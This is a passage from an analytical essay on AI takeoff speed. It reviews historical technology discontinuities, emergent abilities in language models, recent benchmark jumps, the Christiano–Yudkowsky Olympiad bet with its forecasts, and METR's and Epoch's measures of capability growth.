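Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of huge numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. In the growth equation, this means a low $\lambda$. If AI directed the agents, human attention would no longer be a limit, but the lack of variety might remain. Finally, he expects people to keep control of the largest budgets. A company may let an agent run small experiments on its own, but it is unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

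These are good reasons to expect a weaker loop than the simplest equation implies, but Lambert doesn't quantify them, and linear growth is a strong claim. With a fixed stock of chips and a $\lambda$ of 1, software efficiency grows linearly only if $r$ is about 0.5, which is below all the software estimates from Erdil and colleagues. The claim also depends on which measure he has in mind, because exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line on the ECI. Progress could look linear there while the computing power needed for a given task kept halving at regular intervals.

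Companies could test some of this without waiting for a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, with AI agents replacing some of the people to keep the cost down. If 1,000 agents achieved little more than 100 agents did with the same chips, that would strongly support Lambert's second objection. If progress rose nearly in proportion to the number of agents, the cases for a low $\lambda$ and for a tight compute bottleneck would both be much weaker.

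## How often technologies and AI capabilities jump

Christiano expects AI's abilities to improve in small steps, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect some of the important ones to arrive suddenly. The history of other technologies offers a partial check on these views without recursive self-improvement (RSI), because bridges, ships and explosives play no part in their own design. If advances far above trend are common in such technologies, AI could also have one without RSI. If they are rare, anyone who expects one from AI needs a reason to think AI is different.

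### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers sized each advance. They chose a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and collected its record values over time. They then worked out the average yearly progress before each new record, treating the trend as either a straight line or an exponential curve. For a straight line,

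$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since last record}.$$

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it is. In its example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new record plainly broke from it.

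The atomic bomb shows how this works for an exponential trend. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. With more exact dates and values, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, and the other trends the group tried still gave more than 3,000.

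The same bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project. These figures are rough, and the group had no long record of explosives prices to compare them with. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that nuclear and conventional explosives cost about the same to make at first, but estimates that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950.

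AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. People care a great deal about cost, so they search hard for small improvements and usually find them, which keeps progress smooth. Christiano makes the same argument about competitive industries. Nuclear weapons give the argument some support, but they are a single case with poor price data.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the nuclear bomb's jump in explosive power is separate from Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to Fermi's pile. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction.

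### Ten jumps of more than a century

Across the 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Advance | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
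| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
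| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Several of these jumps depended on a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903 but couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. By the time they had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of gradual gains in aircraft speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Missiles caused a similar jump, because an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to get across at all. Someone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that jump. Soares's thresholds might work the same way, with an ability improving steadily for years before it suddenly matters.

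Other jumps came from unusual demand. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. Germany built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, at the expense of accuracy and payload. Size and altitude were not the main purposes of ships and guns, and Grace found that jumps were most common on measures like these. The 16 measures of a single product feature averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This is encouraging for gradualists, since AI companies work hard on overall usefulness.

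Grace also found that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the new superconductors of the 1980s, for example, the yearly rise in the record temperature went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come, and the new pace could matter more for takeoff speed than the jump.

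### How cases and curves affect the count

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent). It treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have had a jump and favoured those that looked promising. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that about a third of these would survive closer study, which leaves about 4 in 50, and adds that even this may be too high.

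The relevant figure for AI also depends on whether we count by time or by progress. Large robust jumps happened in about 0.1 per cent of the years in an average trend, so the chance of one in a given decade would be about 1 per cent. But they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. AI is making a lot of progress in a few years, so the second figure is the better guide to whether it will cross some important level in a jump. Given how AI Impacts chose its cases, the chance should be below one in seven, but that is still too high to ignore.

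Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early, and all the jumps in the warship record disappear. That growth didn't continue, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*. An accelerating curve of AI progress may also fail to continue, with or without recursive self-improvement.

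A count of jumps can also miss rapid progress, as it does with the land speed record. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record's growth rose from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164, about ninety times as fast. Yet the record has no discontinuity when measured against a single straight-line trend through all the data, because many moderate advances came close together. A fast takeoff could happen the same way, with no single step far above trend.

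AI Impacts also leaves out a measure's first step above zero, because every invention produces one. One objection is that human-level AI will be the first of its kind and could start at a high level on something important. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would nearly always show up on some broader, older measure, such as how well someone can turn resources into profit. This is reasonable, but it relies on someone having chosen the right broad measure beforehand.

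Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither has a jump of ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace singled out a program that was four years ahead of trend in 2008. The other trend includes AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet photograph-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against about 25 for its rivals. AI Impacts put it only a few years ahead of trend. The blog post *performance trends in ai* (2017) plots the logarithm of the error rate and shows a nearly straight line with a discontinuity in 2012. The two sources hardly disagree about the data. The contest was two years old, and a jump of a few years is large in a field where tests become obsolete that quickly, so a ten-year cut-off is too coarse for AI.

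### How long AI took to pass people

AI Impacts also measured how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | not stated | high professional only | about 20 |
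| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI took decades to pass through the human range in the four games. It should pass through quickly if, as Yudkowsky has long argued, people differ little in ability compared with the range possible for machines. The early dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play from a television demonstration and its reported effect on IBM's share price, and AI Impacts (2020) gives only a rounded figure for StarCraft.

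The three years for photographs are not really comparable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at 81 per cent, the median score of five people who tried the task. The top level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody spends a lifetime training to label photographs, so the gap between these two levels is much smaller than the gap between a chess novice and a grandmaster.

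Chess programs seem to have improved at about the same pace before and after they passed the best human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program an Elo rating of about 800 in 1957, 2,902 in 2006, when it passed the highest human rating, and 3,558 in July 2020. The gain was about 43 points a year before 2006 and 47 after, though the older ratings come from a different source, so a small difference means little. In Go the pace did change. After decades of slower progress recorded by AI Impacts, AlphaGo and its successors covered the last stretch in about two years. Human-driven progress has therefore both held steady and sped up around the human level.

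### Grace's six domains

MIRI had sponsored a search for this kind of evidence four years before Yudkowsky wrote about AlphaGo Zero. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compiled records for programs that check logical conditions, play chess and Go, simulate physics, factor large numbers, solve scheduling and planning problems, and learn from data. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably take six months to five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

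Most of the records showed fast but fairly smooth progress. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three. Some planning software doubled in speed every year. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, although computing power rose ten-thousandfold in that time. Overall, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

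Grace didn't think such rates would simply carry over, because AI researchers might be more productive than human ones and human-level AI would attract far more money. She also warned that whether progress is speeding up depends on the measure. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its Elo rating grows linearly, and the number of moves it can look ahead grows logarithmically.

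Some of the trends in her data also did not last. In 2013, machine learning looked like the weakest of her fields, with steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. AI Impacts later noted that machine learning had since sped up and that the findings hadn't been updated. Go programs also soon stopped following their trend of improving by one stone a year. The evidence available in 2013 predicted later progress reasonably well in chess but poorly in the fields that mattered most.

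### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language models reopened the question, because some skills seemed to be missing in small models and present in large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called such abilities emergent. Typically, a model does no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, then scores well above it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a test on which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. The 2022 paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), also says that many abilities improve smoothly, while some get worse with scale and others never beat chance.

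In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by harsh scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found sharp jumps on tests that give credit only for a completely correct answer, but smooth curves when they measured the probability a model gave to each correct piece of text.

Suppose an answer has five steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, so the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to a $p$ of about 40, 60 and 96 per cent. Uneven gaps in model size also make the jump look sharper. The second model was about twice as big as the first, but the third was more than 13 times as big as the second. For each doubling in size, $p$ rose by about 18 points between the first and second models and 9 between the second and third, so the underlying skill was improving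 more slowly while the score rose from 8 to 80 per cent.

The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps remained under smooth scoring. It also describes an analysis of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models too. On this account, a model stays at chance on a hard task until its general error in predicting text falls below a critical value. If that value is the same for many models, developers can use it to predict when the next model will acquire the skill, but only after they have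 seen the jump once.

An average score can also stay flat while scores on different questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and then rose steadily. The two patterns cancelled out for a while, and the overall score rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began improving again. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict when this sharp rise would begin.

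Schaeffer and colleagues' reply makes some jumps more predictable, but those jumps can still matter. Someone who needs a working program or a complete proof gets little from four correct steps out of five, so harsh scoring may be the right way to measure usefulness.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Two recent rises are much steeper than anything in chess. Both are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best score among AI models available at its release was 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The foundation reported 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The GPT-6 Astra figure uses the foundation's standard software around the model, so it is the one to compare with earlier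 scores.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved about 98 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In between, Epoch cut the set from 50 problems to 43 and corrected errors across the wider FrontierMath collection, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. However, the revision could hardly account for most of the rise.

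Whether such a rise is a jump in ability depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's odds of solving each question triple every month. If all the questions are equally hard, its score rises from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in a little over five months. If their difficulty is spread evenly over 30 months of progress, the same rise takes about 20 months, even though ability grows at the same rate.

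The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit steady growth on a narrow test fairly well. The odds implied by the overall score roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. AI Impacts' method gives a similar answer. It requires at least two earlier points, so only GPT-6 Astra's score can count as a jump, and that score was three or four months ahead of a straight line through the first two. But three scores can't establish a trend, and nobody knows how ability on this test was changing before March, when models scored almost nothing.

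The narrow-band explanation is also plausible because designers usually build tests around what current AI can't do, so scores on a new test tend to start near zero and have little room to fall. The ECI, which spans many levels of difficulty, stayed close to its earlier trend when GPT-6 Astra arrived. That counts against a sudden leap in general ability, though not against a leap in a few skills.

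The removal of a bottleneck may explain part of the rise. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, it also scored 99.9 per cent with different software, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in context as it works. Much of the remaining shortfall apparently came from how the model handled its own record of the puzzle, rather than from an inability to solve it. As with range in early aeroplanes, one missing component can hide abilities that have been improving for years.

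In 14 months, AI went from failing nearly all of Tier 4's research-level problems to solving nearly all of them, which is fast even though Tier 4 covers only a narrow range of ability near the top. This can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess, which cover the whole range from beginner to champion. The gains also aren't clean evidence about human-driven progress, because by 2026 AI was writing much of the code at the companies that built these models.

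Scores for individual questions would help separate the two explanations. If models solved the puzzles in roughly the order of their difficulty for earlier models, steady progress through a narrow band of difficulty would be the better explanation. If models began solving easy and hard puzzles within the same generation, that would look more like a new general skill.

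## Predictions made in advance, and how they came out

A result helps decide between two views only to the extent that the people holding them gave it different odds beforehand, because either side can usually explain it afterward. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps can cite the rise in FrontierMath scores as one, while someone who expects steady progress can attribute the rise to the problems being similar in difficulty.

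Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For two views $A$ and $B$ and an event $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that AI has a 60 per cent chance of passing some exam by 2028 under $A$ and a 20 per cent chance under $B$. If AI passes, the odds in favour of $A$ triple. If it fails, they halve, because the chance of failure was 40 per cent under $A$ and 80 per cent under $B$. If the chance of passing were 60 per cent under both views, even a dramatic result would not change the odds.

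### How the Olympiad bet came about

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find events in the next few years whose likelihood they disagreed about. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to name anything that he thought 75 per cent likely and Christiano only 25, because he had few confident expectations about the near future. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would be taking a risk too, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

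Yudkowsky named events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including a world economy that doubles within four years and a single training run that costs $10 trillion. Christiano didn't expect a $10 trillion run until after people had faced the main dangers of AI. He gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

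They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, though in some years four are enough.

Christiano first gave an AI about a 1 per cent chance of winning a gold medal in 2024, and then a chance below 4 per cent of winning one by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past papers, imagining how a very impressive automatic theorem prover would do. He thought it might win gold on two of them and could just about do so on four more. This was much better than he had expected, so he raised his estimate to 8 per cent. Yudkowsky started from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a similar event about an 8 per cent chance. He thought that was far too low, so he doubled it to get his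 own estimate.

In February 2022, Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky a 16 per cent chance, that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest time limits at one of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this. They staked only their reputations as forecasters.

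### The gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The year before, a more specialised Google system had scored 28, with more time than contestants get. The 2025 models were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI hadn't arranged official marking, so three former medallists graded its proofs.

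The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with those of students when companies haven't disclosed their methods in advance. A team that might not reach bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold if, for example, its leader could submit only the best of several attempts. His warning also applies to the bet, because an official marker can check a proof without knowing how many attempts came before it.

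Christiano had tried to prevent disputes of this kind. He evidently wrote the comment setting out rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. He required one final proof per problem, with no partial credit and no changes to the system after its makers had seen the questions. A company could not run a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but he would accept its own marking if it looked defensible. The market's probability was 45 per cent at one point before the contest and 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement. According to a comment on the original post, the market later resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

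Christiano was right about the hardest problem. No AI solved problem 6 in 2025, and OpenAI's model produced no solution to it at all. Google's system did solve problem 6 in 2024, but his prediction still held because problem 3 counted as the hardest under his rule when problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The system failed to solve problem 3 that year.

### How far the medal moves the odds

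Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in his favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight, and someone who had given him a quarter would raise that to 40 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

Those calculations assume that the two percentages followed from the two men's theories of AI. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible than 2, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The reader has the better case, because Yudkowsky had doubled somebody else's number and Christiano had spent a few hours with old exam papers. The bet therefore mostly tested their intuitions about competition mathematics.

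Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 2.3 and 2. He gave the first update because a medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling does. But he also wrote that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since companies had invested little in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. This is hard to reconcile with his update on hard takeoff, because his case for a gradual takeoff depends on what happens in crowded fields.

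How AI won the medal also weakens the case for a big change in Christiano's view of takeoff. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win in an easy year. Instead, general models from two of the biggest laboratories won, a year after AI narrowly missed it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were only a small step. On its difficulty scale, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one 50. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. On this account, the main advance was in reliability, because the models got five long proofs right with a single submission each.

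*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* disagrees, arguing that the method matters more than the score. OpenAI said it had used general techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check and had built nothing specially for the Olympiad. If so, the same techniques should have produced gains elsewhere in mathematics. Scores on FrontierMath rose over the following year, which fits this view better than the idea of a small step, although Epoch AI was writing only about what the Olympiad problems themselves could show.

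Both sides' figures imply that a medal by 2025 was unlikely, so the result is better evidence about the rate of progress than about which man to trust. In the comment on Manifold's page, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had made a larger error. In 2021 he predicted that the best AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

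### Christiano's forecasts of 2022

Christiano made a broader set of forecasts in his 2022 reply to Soares and Bensinger. He offered to put numbers on them if the other side disagreed, but gave a probability for only one, so the scores below are judgements.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will automate AI research by doing what people do, such as programming, in small steps and with a lot of human oversight | AI agents write much of the code at leading companies, while people still choose the goals | Mostly right |
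| AI's usefulness will rise continuously, with fairly smooth trends in commercially important work | Each generation has been useful and has improved on the last, though scores on some narrow tests have shot up | Mostly right |
| The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading models | Right |
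| New ways of using large models will cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by 2 or perhaps 10 times, not 100 | Models that reason at length before answering may have beaten this on some tasks | Unsettled |
| Most progress will come from bigger models, better data and training goals, better designs and training methods, and teams of models (50 per cent) | Most advances fit one of these headings | Probably right, but the list is broad |
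| When AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year of value elsewhere | AI revenue is above $100 billion a year, and nobody has established that research has doubled in pace | On course, but unsettled |

The first forecast is the most useful of those that can already be scored. Today's coding agents work much like human programmers, without anything like Yudkowsky's "codic cortex". The forecaster was less accurate about how they would learn, expecting them to rely heavily on imitating people. OpenAI credited its Olympiad result largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

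Christiano's forecast of AI's economic value is the most relevant to takeoff, because his argument implies that AI will already be changing the economy by the time it doubles the pace of research. His middle estimate was that AI would by then be producing about $1 trillion a year outside research. If AI had doubled the pace of research while earning almost nothing outside the laboratories, his whole argument for a gradual takeoff would be in doubt.

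That isn't what has happened. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's sales at the end of July at more than $65 billion a year. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, which would bring the two companies' total to about $135 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and both figures are yearly rates calculated from a recent period's sales. Other companies also sell AI, so the industry's total is higher.

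Revenue can understate or overstate the value produced. A customer who pays $20 for something that saves $100 of work gains $80 that isn't counted in revenue, while a company that pays for an AI service and gets nothing out of it adds revenue but no value. Christiano's forecast also excludes AI research, which some customers use these models for. Even so, his lower figure of hundreds of billions looks achievable. His middle estimate would require the systems to produce about seven times as much value as these two companies collect in revenue.

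The other half of the forecast is harder to check, because the pace of AI research can differ from the rate of improvement on standard benchmarks, which Christiano thought people could keep using to measure it. Benchmark scores can rise twice as fast because companies bought more chips, even if research is no faster. Research can also double in pace while scores rise at the old rate, if each improvement has become harder to find. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would more than satisfy his condition, but it is probably too high. If the true figure is below two, the condition hasn't been met, and revenue has more time to grow before it is.

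### Who has to make the predictions

These successes can't be used to calculate odds against Soares or Yudkowsky, because neither gave competing figures. Soares and Bensinger had objected that critics should ask what a theory predicts before saying it has failed. Christiano then asked for their predictions about the next five years. If they had none, he thought it fair to judge their view by what he would have predicted if he had taken it more seriously.

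Soares replied that he had wanted questions about particular systems instead. Someone would train a system on a particular task, describe the set-up, and ask him to guess how well it had done before revealing the result. He found this much easier than predicting what the whole field would achieve, about which he had no sharp expectations. He accepted that anyone willing to make sharper predictions about the field could win points from him.

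Questions like these would fairly test how well Soares understands existing systems, but they would reveal much less about takeoff speed, since a person could predict today's models perfectly and still be wrong about what happens once AI does the research. To test his idea of thresholds, Soares would have to name the abilities he expects to arrive abruptly and give higher odds of that than Christiano does.

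Christiano's main complaint was that if the two sides agree about everything that will happen in the next five years, nothing in those years can count as evidence for either. A view whose predictions differ from its rival's only at the very end can still be true, but its supporters can't cite AlphaGo or GPT-3 as confirmation. This seems right, and it also applies to gradualists who cite each year of smooth progress as evidence for their view.

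Yudkowsky argued in his defence that the future is hard to predict and that people are too confident about what AI won't do. He once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to. AI reached the level that researcher had specified the year after the deadline. Yudkowsky concluded that such confidence is reliable for about two years at most. The Olympiad result slightly supports him, since it came less than four years after Christiano called it very unlikely.

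Someone who finds the future hard to predict can still be tested, because they should give moderate odds to many surprises that others nearly rule out, and some of those surprises should then happen. Christiano worked through an example with eight bets, where he gives each event a 4 per cent chance and Yudkowsky gives it 12. If none of the events happens, the odds double in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, they shift in Yudkowsky's favour by a factor of about 1.6. The eight bets would therefore provide evidence even though neither man expects any particular event to happen. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, which events in AI seldom are. In practice, the two men agreed on only one such bet.

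### A slow panel and a fast scenario

Two larger forecasting efforts have erred in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. FRI defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

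Nobody can score those dates yet, but FRI also asks about nearer events. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted faster progress for that year than occurred. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although most of the events the scenario described were on schedule. The group was grading its own forecasts, but the result was unfavourable to it.

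At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the forecast's publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027. That is a modest error for a forecast that many people found absurdly fast. But the grading covers only the period before takeoff, and the predictions for 2025 barely tested the research speed-up on which the scenario's 13-month takeoff depends.

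## How fast AI capabilities have been measured to grow

Grading a forecast like *AI 2027* requires a measure of progress that works for many models over several years. A single test rarely lasts that long, because once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't measure improvement in later models. The two most widely used measures are METR's time horizon, expressed in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

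### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

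$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The chance of success is 50 per cent when $t = h$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

A model with a two-hour time horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

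METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026, using a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
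| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures are not exactly comparable with these.

The doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks. For the first row below, METR combined its new estimates with old ones for the earliest models.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
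|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means that the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold.

METR's latest results were published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). They include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, which is slower than the 89-day doubling time implies, but the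 difference doesn't show that progress slowed because METR changed the tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI borrowed its method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

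$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

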